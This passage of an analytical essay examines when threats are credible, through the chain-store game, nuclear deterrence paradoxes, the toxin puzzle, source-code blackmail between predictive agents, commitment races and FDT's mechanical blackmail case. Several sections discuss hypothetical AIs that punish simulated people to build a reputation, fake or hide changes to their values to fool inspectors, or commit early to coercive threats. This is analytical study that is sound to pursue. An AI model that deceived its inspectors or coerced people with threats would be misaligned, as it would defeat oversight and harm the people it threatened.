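Now suppose that p is less than 1/2 in the second-to-last town. If an ordinary store shares the market there, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the last competitor will enter. But if ordinary stores always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would still enter. In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights only some of the time, just often enough that a store seen fighting is as likely to be tough as ordinary. The last competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out two-thirds of the time. The ordinary store's expected gain from fighting then equals its loss, because it loses 2 by fighting and has a two-thirds chance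 of gaining 3.

A store is tough with probability p, and a tough store always fights. Tough stores account for half of all fights in the second-last town, so the total chance of a fight there is 2p. The competitor there stays out if 2p is more than 1/2, so p only has to exceed 1/4. Each additional town still to come halves this threshold. With all 20 towns still to come, a suspicion of less than one in a million that the store is tough is enough to keep the first competitor out.

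If p is 1 in 100, competitors stay out as long as at least seven towns remain, because the threshold is 1/128 with seven towns to go and 1/64 with six. The first 14 competitors therefore stay out, and an ordinary store earns 5 from each of their towns. Its expected total is 82, compared with 40 when everyone knew it was ordinary.

The ordinary store's threat is real in those 14 towns, even though no fighting happens there. If the third competitor did enter, the store would fight, because by sharing it would gain 2 but lose 33, the extra 3 it expects from each of the next 11 towns. The competitors' false suspicion that the store may enjoy fighting gives it a reason to carry out the punishment, whereas in the case of the doctored hostage photograph, belief only substitutes for a real punishment policy.

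The policy weakens near the end. When the fifteenth competitor enters, an ordinary store fights with probability of about 0.31. If it fights, the next competitor's suspicion rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 32, and if it shares the market, the suspicion vanishes. A fight raises suspicion only because an ordinary store would often have shared instead.

### When carrying out a threat buys belief

Suppose that m later targets will see a punishment and that it makes each of them more likely to comply by an amount d. Leaving aside the cost of punishing anyone who still refuses, the demonstration pays if

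m × d × b > k

With b = 10 and k = 30, punishing one refusal would be worthwhile if 20 later targets saw it and each became 20 percentage points more likely to comply. The expected gain would be 20 × 0.2 × 10 = 40, which is more than k. With ten such targets, the gain would be 20, which is less than k.

If there are no later targets, as in the last of Selten's towns, m is zero. It is also zero if nobody learns of the punishment, as Bentham pointed out about secret punishments. The French defendants who sat through other people's cases learned nothing from them, which suggests that being nearby is not enough either. Later targets must also take the punishment as a sign of how the threatener would treat them, and they won't if they already know exactly what it wants.

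A target must also see the demonstration before it chooses, and it must choose before its own punishment is settled. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* describes a company that leaves its employees alone in the vault every Friday to collect their wages. On Monday it fires anyone it predicts would steal, and its predictions are highly reliable. The firings give the other employees evidence that the threat is credible. But an employee who reaches the vault on Friday was not fired on Monday. Even if she fully believes in the policy, she has nothing to fear from stealing, so r and s are both zero for her. The paper notes that CDT and EDT would both let her take the money, but some other decision theories, including FDT, would not.

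### An AI with a reputation to make

Roko's AI might torture copies of people who had refused to help it in order to build a reputation for carrying out its threats. This is one possible reply to the objection that the AI would have no reason to punish anyone after the event. If punishment did build such a reputation, even an AI that follows CDT would have a reason to punish, and a donor who foresaw this would have a reason to pay.

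But by the time Roko's AI can punish anybody, all the donors have already chosen. The AI is like a chain store whose 20 competitors all decide before it opens. No price war could influence any of them, so m is zero for this threat.

The AI might make other demands of people who are alive once it exists, and they could be an audience for the punishment. But it can speak to them directly and punish the first who refuses, as the chain store would. Punishing long-dead donors would add something only if it persuaded the living of something they could not learn more easily.

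The AI would find it hard to prove to observers that it had carried out the punishment, because the torture takes place inside a computer. It could show them a convincing recording instead, a modern form of Bentham's dummy, and observers who could not tell the difference would have no reason to be impressed by either. Anyone able to inspect the AI's workings well enough to confirm that a copy is really suffering could probably also see what the AI would do to them, and would not need a demonstration. The punishment would therefore make later threats more believable only to observers who can verify the suffering but not the policy behind it.

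Observers might also draw a different lesson from the one the AI intended. They would see it punish people for disobeying a demand that nobody had ever sent them, and might wonder which unsent demands they themselves were already failing to meet. Like telishment, this would make people think punishment was more likely even if they complied, and so give them less reason to obey.

The reply works better if the AI wants a successor. Suppose people are deciding whether to help build a second AI, and the first AI wants them to hurry. It could punish those who failed to help create it, which might convince these people that the second AI will do the same. They exist, have not yet chosen, and could in principle learn of the punishment, so the first AI would have an ordinary causal reason to punish the donors Roko was worried about. But the gain would come from the second AI's earlier arrival, which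 isn't part of Roko's scenario, and the first AI would still have to prefer this to asking for help or threatening people itself.

A donor may also suspect that the AI will be cruel by nature, just as the competitors suspect that the store is tough. In Selten's towns, a 1 per cent suspicion has a disproportionate effect because it gives an ordinary store a reason to act tough. Either type of store would be certain to fight if the first competitor entered. Roko's AI has no such reason to imitate a cruel one, since its donors cannot see what it does. A donor who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI is cruel faces only a 1 per cent chance of punishment, and a cruel AI might not spare the people who paid.

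## Nuclear retaliation: a threat made so that it need not be carried out

A chain store that starts a price war in one town may deter competitors in the next, but a country that has suffered an all-out nuclear attack has nobody left to deter. Firing its own missiles would not bring back its dead, and it would kill millions of people in the attacking country who had no say in the attack. Yet the expectation that it would fire them may be the reason nobody attacks. If a government ever carries out this threat, the threat has already failed to prevent an attack.

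The country that would retaliate is the threatener, its rival is the target, and the rival complies by not attacking. Unlike a kidnapper, this threatener wants to prevent a crime rather than profit from one, so it is harder to say that it should stop making threats.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation in the hardest version of this position. The nation can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate, and this intention would very likely deter the attack. Retaliating would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

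The nation cannot rely on bluffing, because it fears that leaks or spies would expose the bluff. Kavka granted that deterrence depends only on what the attacker believes and that bluffing will usually be promising, so few real situations fit his description. But a bluff is likely to fail if the defender lies badly, is a group that must make decisions collectively, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. He added that strategists such as Herman Kahn often claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate.

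### What sincerity adds

Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 60 million, and the defender counts every death equally. The chance of an attack is 10 per cent if the defender makes no threat, 4 per cent if it bluffs, and 2 per cent if it has a real policy of retaliating and its rival knows this.

| What the defender does | Chance of attack | Deaths if attacked | Expected deaths |
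|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 10% | 100 million | 10 million |
| Bluffs | 4% | 100 million | 4 million |
| Has the policy, and its rival knows | 2% | 160 million | 3.2 million |
| Has the policy, but its rival has no idea | 10% | 160 million | 16 million |

The bluff, which has no policy of retaliation behind it, prevents 6 million of the 10 million expected deaths. A sincere threat prevents only 0.8 million more, because it saves 2 million lives by making an attack less likely but adds 1.2 million deaths from the retaliation that would follow any attack. A policy unknown to the rival is the worst of the four options, since it adds deaths without deterring anyone.

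The sincere policy does better than the bluff only because the rival can sometimes tell them apart. Suppose that an undetected bluff deters as well as a sincere policy, leaving a 2 per cent chance of attack, and that an exposed bluff is no better than making no threat. A 4 per cent chance of attack under the bluff then implies that the rival has a one in four chance of detecting it, because 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. If the defender could reduce the chance of detection below 15 per cent, the bluff would lead to fewer expected deaths than the policy. If the rival could never detect a bluff, its belief would not track the defender's real policy at all, and the sincere policy would add 1.2 million expected deaths and prevent none.

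The comparison also depends on how many people the retaliation would kill. If it would kill 100 million instead of 60 million, the bluff and the policy would each result in 4 million expected deaths. Above 100 million, the bluff is better.

A government can use these figures to choose a policy in advance, but they no longer apply after an attack, because retaliating would raise the death toll from 100 million to 160 million and prevent nothing.

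### Whether a good policy justifies the act

Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention even when carrying it out would be wrong. This contradicts what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny and others had used that principle to condemn nuclear deterrence.

The principle usually works well, because the main effect of an intention is the act it leads to. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better man if the neighbour never insults him again. But a government forms a deterrent intention to influence someone else. The intention can do this without being carried out, and if it succeeds, the situation in which the government would act on it never arises.

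A rational and morally good leader may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. If he sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, he can pledge to do it anyway, but Kavka thought this would only be trying to have the intention. The leader could give control of the missiles to somebody vengeful or to a machine. Otherwise, he would have to turn himself into a person who would retaliate, perhaps through a programme of re-education. Kavka called this self-corruption and argued that it could be morally right. He compared a leader who refuses to corrupt himself, one who succeeds, and one who sincerely tries and fails, and observed that we tend to admire the third most.

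David Gauthier rejected the idea that a rational leader would have to become irrational. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation best serves the leader's aims, then it is rational both to adopt the policy and to carry it out, even though the retaliation itself serves none of those aims.

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) set out this argument along with an objection by Mark Vorobej. Suppose an act is rational whenever it comes from the most useful disposition to have. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once the attack has happened it is more useful to be disposed not to. A leader who chooses his dispositions by their results should therefore change his mind after an attack. He can foresee this, so he cannot rationally intend to retaliate in the first place.

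Gauthier replied that only a leader who stands by his old policies can deter anyone. MacIntosh answered that being such a leader is useful only until the attack. He also thought Gauthier seemed to conclude that retaliation is rational on the grounds that this would be convenient. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if earlier commitments ensured that the threatener would carry out its threats.

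MacIntosh nevertheless agreed that retaliation could be rational, for a different reason. He argued that a leader should acquire new aims if having them would better serve his present ones, and that once he wants to retaliate, retaliating is rational. Changing one's aims in this way is very close to self-corruption, though MacIntosh thought reason required it.

Gauthier later narrowed his view. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs his neighbour's help but will retire to Florida after the harvest, so he has nothing to gain by helping in return. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the first farmer means to repay him. Gauthier argued that the first farmer should give a sincere assurance and keep it, because this is the best overall course of action he can choose. He cannot give a sincere assurance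 while planning to break it.

This reasoning requires that keeping a commitment leave a person better off than if he had made none. The farmer meets that condition because exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone. A leader who retaliates does not, because his threat failed to prevent the attack and retaliating adds to the deaths. According to a later article by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory covered both assurances and threats, but his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

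In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) agreed with Kavka and denied that there was any inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He admitted that the right act might cause the wrong one if deterrence failed. Likewise, he thought an officer who is ready to launch the missiles may be both protecting his country in the best way possible and prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on the officer unless there was to be a Last Judgment.

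Lewis is more convincing than Gauthier on this point. In the example, having the policy reduces expected deaths before an attack, but acting on it after an attack increases them. One can therefore consistently approve of having the policy and condemn acting on it. But a leader who accepts Lewis's view still has the threatener's problem, since he expects to have no good reason to retaliate once attacked.

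Gauthier also complained that the usual theory of rationality can leave its followers worse off than they need be. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) rejects a defence of that theory by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who blamed such losses on people's inability to bind themselves. Meacham also noted that binding doesn't help a follower of CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the boxes before the player is born. A government can bind itself before its rival decides whether to attack, but Roko's AI, like the unborn player, does not yet exist when it would need to bind itself.

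### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) separates having an intention from acting on it, using an example that doesn't involve nuclear weapons. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You may then decide not to drink and still keep the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

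The billionaire pays you for having a policy, whether or not you ever carry it out. The scanner detects perfectly whether you have it, so a bluff earns nothing.

The money is harder to win than it seems, because by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. If you plan to pour it away, you don't intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that you would find the intention extremely difficult or impossible to form. He thought that our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. The million dollars gives you an excellent reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller (2019) noted in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about exactly what prevents you from forming the intention.

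A leader who wants to deter an attack has the same problem, although he will have to act only if deterrence fails. Gauthier's later view treats the two cases differently because it requires that carrying out a plan leave a person better off than if he had never adopted it. Someone who drinks the toxin after receiving the million meets this condition, since he is still better off than if he had turned down the offer, but a leader who retaliates does not.

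If Kavka is right, a threatener cannot acquire a punishment policy just by seeing that one would be useful. It also needs something that will make it punish when the time comes, such as a machine or a desire for revenge. Lewis considered what would happen if such a desire were implanted in someone. Acting on it would be rational in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one of the person's desires, but it would not serve his desires as a whole. An agent that follows a logical decision theory might need no implanted desire, just as it needs none to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

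Wapner (2024) replaced the perfect scanner with a lie detector that makes mistakes. By his account, current methods correctly identify roughly 70 to 80 per cent of honest statements and a similar share of lies. At 75 per cent for both, someone who really intends to drink wins the million three times in four, and a liar wins it one time in four. A real intention is then worth $500,000 more than a lie on average, leaving aside the day of illness. If the detector were no better than tossing a coin, both would win half the time, and nobody would have a reason to form the intention. Likewise, a threatener has no reason to adopt a real policy of punishment if the target cannot tell it from a bluff.

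### A machine, a bluff and a sealed letter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would automatically destroy life on Earth if it detected a sufficiently large nuclear attack. He did not recommend building one. The machine would solve the threatener's problem, because nobody would have to decide to retaliate after the attack.

Some philosophers have argued that if a machine may retaliate, a person may too. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discussed Larry Alexander's version of this argument. Alexander held that if it is legitimate to threaten a wrongdoer, it is legitimate to program a machine to carry out the threat, and therefore also to carry it out by hand, as long as the wrongdoer had notice. He accepted that a town could then set up a machine gun to fire automatically at people trespassing on the courthouse lawn,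 if it gave them enough warning.

Finkelstein objected that the step from the machine to the person leaves out the hardest part, which is that a person who retaliates by hand has to choose again after the threat has failed. Whoever sets up the machine chooses only once, while the threat can still prevent the offence. So even if building the machine were justified, firing the missiles by hand might not be.

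A retaliation machine also cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union put into service a partly automatic system called Perimeter, designed to let a small crew in a protected bunker order a launch if nuclear explosions had cut off the country's leaders. The Soviet government did not announce it, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Rivals already feared ordinary Soviet retaliation, but a system they had not heard of could not add to that fear. It may have influenced Soviet leaders, who would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they trusted the system to retaliate later.

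A working machine therefore guarantees the policy of retaliation but does not by itself make the rival believe in it. A dummy would deter just as well for as long as it fooled the rival.

Lewis thought that a country with a large nuclear arsenal hardly needs either. He argued that a leader under attack could never know that retaliation was pointless. The leader would not know how much of his country had survived or how many missiles the enemy had left, and a counterattack might destroy some of them. A decent leader can therefore sincerely hold a policy of retaliating only if it seems likely to do some good. Lewis believed this policy provided "deterrence galore", so he did not consider real nuclear deterrence paradoxical.

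A rival may fear something much worse than that policy. American war plans included "massive attack options", which Lewis hoped and believed nobody intended to use. A scholar in Canberra had described them in an unclassified article, so the Soviet government presumably knew about them, but it could not tell which plans the Americans would follow or what they might do in anger. The threat was close to a bluff, although the missiles and plans were real.

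Kavka and Kenny suspected that a threat of all-out retaliation must still lie behind the smaller ones. Lewis replied that the smaller threats were frightening enough, and that the United States had apparently deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was puny by the standards of 1984. The Stalin example is weak evidence, because he might not have attacked anyway, and even if the American threat did restrain him, we cannot tell from this whether the threat was sincere.

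Bluffs may also last longer in nuclear strategy than in law enforcement. Finkelstein assumed that large-scale bluffing could not fool people for long. If the police threatened to shoot fleeing suspects but never did, suspects would eventually notice. But no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so a rival has no past refusals to retaliate to learn from. It has to rely on spies, published plans and its impression of the people in charge.

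A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's ballistic missile submarines, with instructions to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" stay locked in a safe on board, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister may have ordered retaliation, forbidden it or left the decision to the commander, and a rival's spies would have little chance of finding out which.

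Suppose a rival's uncertainty keeps the chance of an attack at 3 per cent, whatever is in the letters. On the earlier figures, expected deaths are 4.8 million with an order to retaliate and 3 million with an order not to. A prime minister who counts every death equally should therefore forbid retaliation and tell nobody. In that case, the rival's belief that retaliation is possible deters it even though there is no real policy to retaliate.

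But the prime minister also has to keep the decision secret outside the letter. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said publicly that he would not use nuclear weapons if he became prime minister. If he had taken office, a rival would have had a good idea of what he had written in his letter.

A rival can also work through the same figures. If it is sure that the prime minister counts every death equally and believes the letters will stay secret, it will expect the letters to forbid retaliation, and the chance of an attack will rise again. Secrecy therefore protects the country only while the rival is unsure how the prime minister thinks, because a rival that could reproduce the prime minister's reasoning exactly would know what the letters say.

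## The baron and the countess: blackmail between agents that can predict each other

In Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), a baron is having an affair with a countess and threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Each can work out exactly how the other will decide. Armstrong based the post on a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop.

If the countess pays, she loses 10 and the baron gains 10. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100. The payoffs, with the baron's first, are these:

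| | She pays | She does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

In the notation used so far, b and c are both 10, and k and L are both 100. The countess can only pay or not pay, but the baron chooses between four tactics, each of which is a rule for responding to her:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her best response | Result |
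|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Not pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron has to predict a countess who is also predicting him, which looks like an infinite regress. He avoids it by assuming that she will correctly predict whichever tactic he considers, then working out how she would respond. Blackmail gives him the best result, so he adopts it and she pays.

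Because the countess pays, Armstrong's baron never reveals the affair, so it doesn't matter how much revealing it would hurt him. He could just as well threaten to reveal the affair, burn down his palace and boil himself in tar.

Armstrong lists four things the baron needs. He must decide late enough that he can react to what the countess does but she cannot react to what he does. He must be able to commit to the blackmail tactic, and she must find this commitment plausible. Between ordinary people, as Schelling noted, a fake commitment would work just as well if she believed it. One reader complained that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part, committing credibly to something one would clearly rather not do.

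### Reading each other's code

Armstrong then turns the baron and the countess into two programs that exchange source code. Plausibility is no longer one of Armstrong's conditions. The conditions are now that the countess treats the baron's decision as a fixed fact she cannot influence, and that he knows this about her. Her program runs his until it determines which tactic he uses, then picks the response that leaves her better off. His program checks that hers works this way and tests the four tactics on it.

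This baron cannot bluff the countess, just as Bob could not bluff Alice. If he is programmed to stay silent after a refusal, his tactic is not-a-word, whatever he announces, and she keeps her money. She now believes the threat only if he really has a policy of punishing refusal, but he still never has to punish her, because the instruction to reveal the affair never runs.

Two programs that try to simulate each other might run forever, and Armstrong admitted that his could do so against some opponents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that avoids this. The program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of the program will each find a proof and cooperate if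 the length limit is high enough.

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents cannot both have it over each other, because each would need the other to treat its decision as fixed. He pointed out in the comments that the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. Like Bob, the baron would not blackmail a countess who was sure to refuse.

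The countess who can be blackmailed would be better off if she could not read the baron's code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) contains a small game with the same feature. The first player has a move that is better for it whatever the second player does, so the second player can count on that move and gets 2. But if the second player can simulate the first before moving, the first does better by choosing its other move, and the second gets only 1.

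*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) proves a more general result about a player who, like the baron, sees the other player's choice before responding. If the other player can simulate his responses, he can respond as harshly as possible to every choice except one, and push her payoff from that choice down to the most she could have guaranteed herself against someone determined to hurt her. The countess can guarantee herself only −100, so a baron free to name his price could demand almost 100. She then has no reason to simulate him.

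*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises earlier work on agents that can spend resources to simulate each other. Simulation can lead them to cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off "by enabling new threats".

### When the reading is unreliable

Most agents are only partly predictable. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

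Suppose the countess can tell a sincere baron from a bluffer with a certain accuracy, and pays only if she judges him sincere. A sincere baron gains 10 when she judges correctly and loses 100 when she doesn't, because he then has to reveal the affair. A bluffer gains 10 when she judges wrongly and nothing otherwise.

| Her accuracy | A sincere baron expects | A bluffer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45 | 5 |
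| 75% | −17.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | −1 | 1 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

A real policy does better than a bluff only if the countess is right more than 11 times in 12, or about 92 per cent of the time. In general, her accuracy has to exceed (b + k)/(2b + k). This threshold rises with k, so the cost of the boiling tar matters after all. If carrying out the threat cost the baron 10,000, the countess would have to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

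Bluffing also requires some barons to be sincere. If the countess knows that every baron is a bluffer, she should refuse them all, however sincere they seem. But a very small number of sincere barons is enough, perhaps ones who would enjoy the scandal. The countess loses 100 if she refuses a sincere baron and only 10 if she pays. So if her judgments are 90 per cent accurate, she should pay anyone she judges sincere as long as at least one baron in 80 is. If more than half are sincere, she should pay even the ones she takes for bluffers.

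Topper tested how accurate such readings must be in a simulated population of 10,000 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a signal about its opponent's type. When the signals were right 60 per cent of the time or less, agents following functional decision theory (FDT) always defected and did no better than agents following CDT. At about 65 per cent, the FDT agents started to cooperate with opponents they took to be of their own type, and eventually dominated the population. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and the baron needs much better accuracy because he loses ten times what he hopes to gain if his reading is wrong.

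Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs in a prisoner's dilemma where each had only partial information about its opponent. They found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. This is recent evidence that being able to partly read an opponent can change what agents do, but the game had no threats, so it can't show whether more transparency would also lead to more blackmail.

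A threatener has a motive to mislead anyone who reads its code. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AI that could change what it values so that others believe its threats. The AI would do better by its original values if it faked the change, so other agents should look for evidence that is hard to fake. The AI might even make the change but hide a virus near its code that later restores its old values. An inspector who missed the virus would correctly find a wish to punish, but that wish might be gone by the time anyone refused the threat.

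### Whether anyone can commit "first"

One of Armstrong's readers asked what would stop the countess from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. If the baron has already committed himself, committing afterwards is useless to her, because she knows he will reveal the affair if she refuses. Her commitment helps only if he learns of it before he makes his threat.

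A third reader replied that one program can't commit before another, because each program's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including those it has never analyzed. A program can only show the other side commitments that were in its code all along.

Others objected that a program can rewrite its own code. The baron might read the countess's code, see that she would pay, and turn himself into a blackmailer. But her code could also take into account what he was before, and refuse to pay anyone who had rewritten himself to exploit her. He would see this and have no reason to do it.

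The disagreement was partly about the word "first", which one of its defenders said meant the order in which the parties learn of each other's commitments. If the countess committed to a policy covering all blackmailers before she had heard of any, the date of her commitment doesn't matter. But one party still has to adapt to the other's policy, and the fact that both have source code doesn't determine which one. Armstrong decided this by writing a countess who takes the baron's tactic as given.

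Formal work usually settles this through the rules of the game. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, come close to providing them. In the simplest example, one player has a coin and chooses whether to give it to a second player, who can then trigger a nuclear annihilation that kills them both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the threat is empty. If the second player can commit beforehand to annihilation unless it receives the coin, it gets the coin and nobody dies.

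The threat works in this example even though the threatener's own loss is infinite. It only requires an outcome that the target likes less than handing over the coin.

The result depends on who commits first. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a new British prime minister who learns that an enemy has ordered its submarines to attack if the letters of last resort order retaliation. The enemy's spies are certain to find out what is in the letters. Ordering retaliation would bring about the attack it was meant to prevent, and forbidding it would leave the country defenceless. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if such commitments don't change its equilibria, whatever order the players make them in. Resilience is easy to check for two players who can see every move, but computationally hard to check in general. Of two published escrow schemes for online sales, only one was resilient.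 In the other, a seller could force buyers to dispute delivery of goods they had received, and so to lose their deposits.

### Committing before thinking

If the advantage goes to whoever makes the other side adapt, both sides have a reason to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen between "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will give in to anyone who credibly threatens them.

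A consequentialist that studies its opponent before committing may discover that the opponent has already committed, and will then give way. It can avoid this by committing before it looks. As in the argument among Armstrong's readers, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. *The Commitment Races problem* adds that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining, because others are observing the agent's thoughts. The transparency that protects the countess from bluffs therefore also pushes agents to adopt real punishment policies early.

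If the baron commits to revealing the affair should the countess refuse, and she commits to refusing, each without first predicting what the other will do, then he reveals it and each of them loses 100. Neither was bluffing, and even if they can predict each other perfectly afterwards, it is too late for either to adapt.

Committing blind is more tempting when carrying out the threat would do the blackmailer less harm. Suppose that if both wait, each is equally likely to get their way. The baron then expects 5 from waiting if the countess also waits, and 0 if she has already committed. Committing blind gets him 10 if she waits and −100 if she has already committed. He should therefore do it only if he thinks the chance that she has already committed is less than 1 in 21. If the scandal would set him back by only 10 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 1 in 3.

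Good intentions may not prevent conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and one of them can use no more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 6.25 to the AI that can use all 10 and 3.75 to the other. If the AI that can use all 10 asks for 6.25 as its fair share, the other may see this as bullying, and they end up at war.

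Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents might make such stupid commitments, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they know least. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem for AI, but he thought the stakes justified much more work on them.

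### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair and someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for $5. Yudkowsky would accept a demand for $8 with a probability just under 5/8. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the probability that Yudkowsky accepts depends only on the size of the demand.

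The article *ultimatum game* explains why it is better not to refuse every unfair offer. If agents always refused, two who disagreed by a single cent about what was fair would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, someone who tries to keep $5.01 still gets a deal about 99.8 per cent of the time.

His policy can lose him money. Suppose he accepts a demand for $6 in 82 per cent of cases. The demander expects $4.92, but he himself expects only $3.28, less than the $4 he would get by always accepting. In the other 18 per cent of cases, neither of them gets any of the $10. These losses don't occur if the demander foresees the policy and asks for $5. But some demanders will have committed themselves too early or will sincerely think $6 is fair, and he has to actually refuse them some of the time.

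The countess could use the same method by paying a sincere blackmailer only 90 per cent of the time. He would then expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so he would do better to leave her alone. But if he had committed himself without reading her code, she would lose 19 on average instead of 10.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, but said an agent who reasons like Yudkowsky is not a consequentialist in his sense. He was also not confident that the AIs people build would reason that way. Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky answered that he had been describing properties a solution should have, and that he didn't know how to derive one from first principles.

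## Mechanical blackmail: a target known to refuse

Refusing some of the time suits bargaining, where two sides may honestly disagree about a fair price. A target of plain blackmail could instead refuse every time. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tested this policy in *Functional Decision Theory* on a case they called mechanical blackmail.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program automatically sends the target a letter explaining this. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. Her predictions are always right. In the notation used so far, b and c are both $1,000, and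 k and L are both $1,000,000.

This blackmailer has solved the threatener's problem, which Ellsberg also described in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), by leaving the punishment to a machine. When the letter arrives, the chance of punishment is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it pays, so the threat is fully credible.

The threat is causal, since the target receives a letter about a program that is really running. But the target's influence on the blackmailer is acausal, because she forecasts the target's answer before she sends anything. She corresponds to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and the target to the player.

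### With the letter in hand

A CDT agent takes the running program as given, because nothing it does now can change that. It can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, because paying is now evidence that it will lose $1,000 and refusing is evidence that it will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees that either agent would pay and so starts the program.

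An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure answered such a letter with "pay" or with "refuse". If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", she predicts that and never starts the program. The agent refuses because losing nothing is better than losing $1,000. It would refuse even while holding the letter, because when it considers refusing, it imagines a world in which the letter never came.

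CDT and EDT agents can also see the advantage of being someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both would pay for a chance to commit to refusing in advance. Without that chance, they give blackmailers a reason to target them.

An agent that follows EDT also gives in to letters that contain no threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the AI would respond to a request for $100 million. He sends the request if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would not pay. His message explains this rule.

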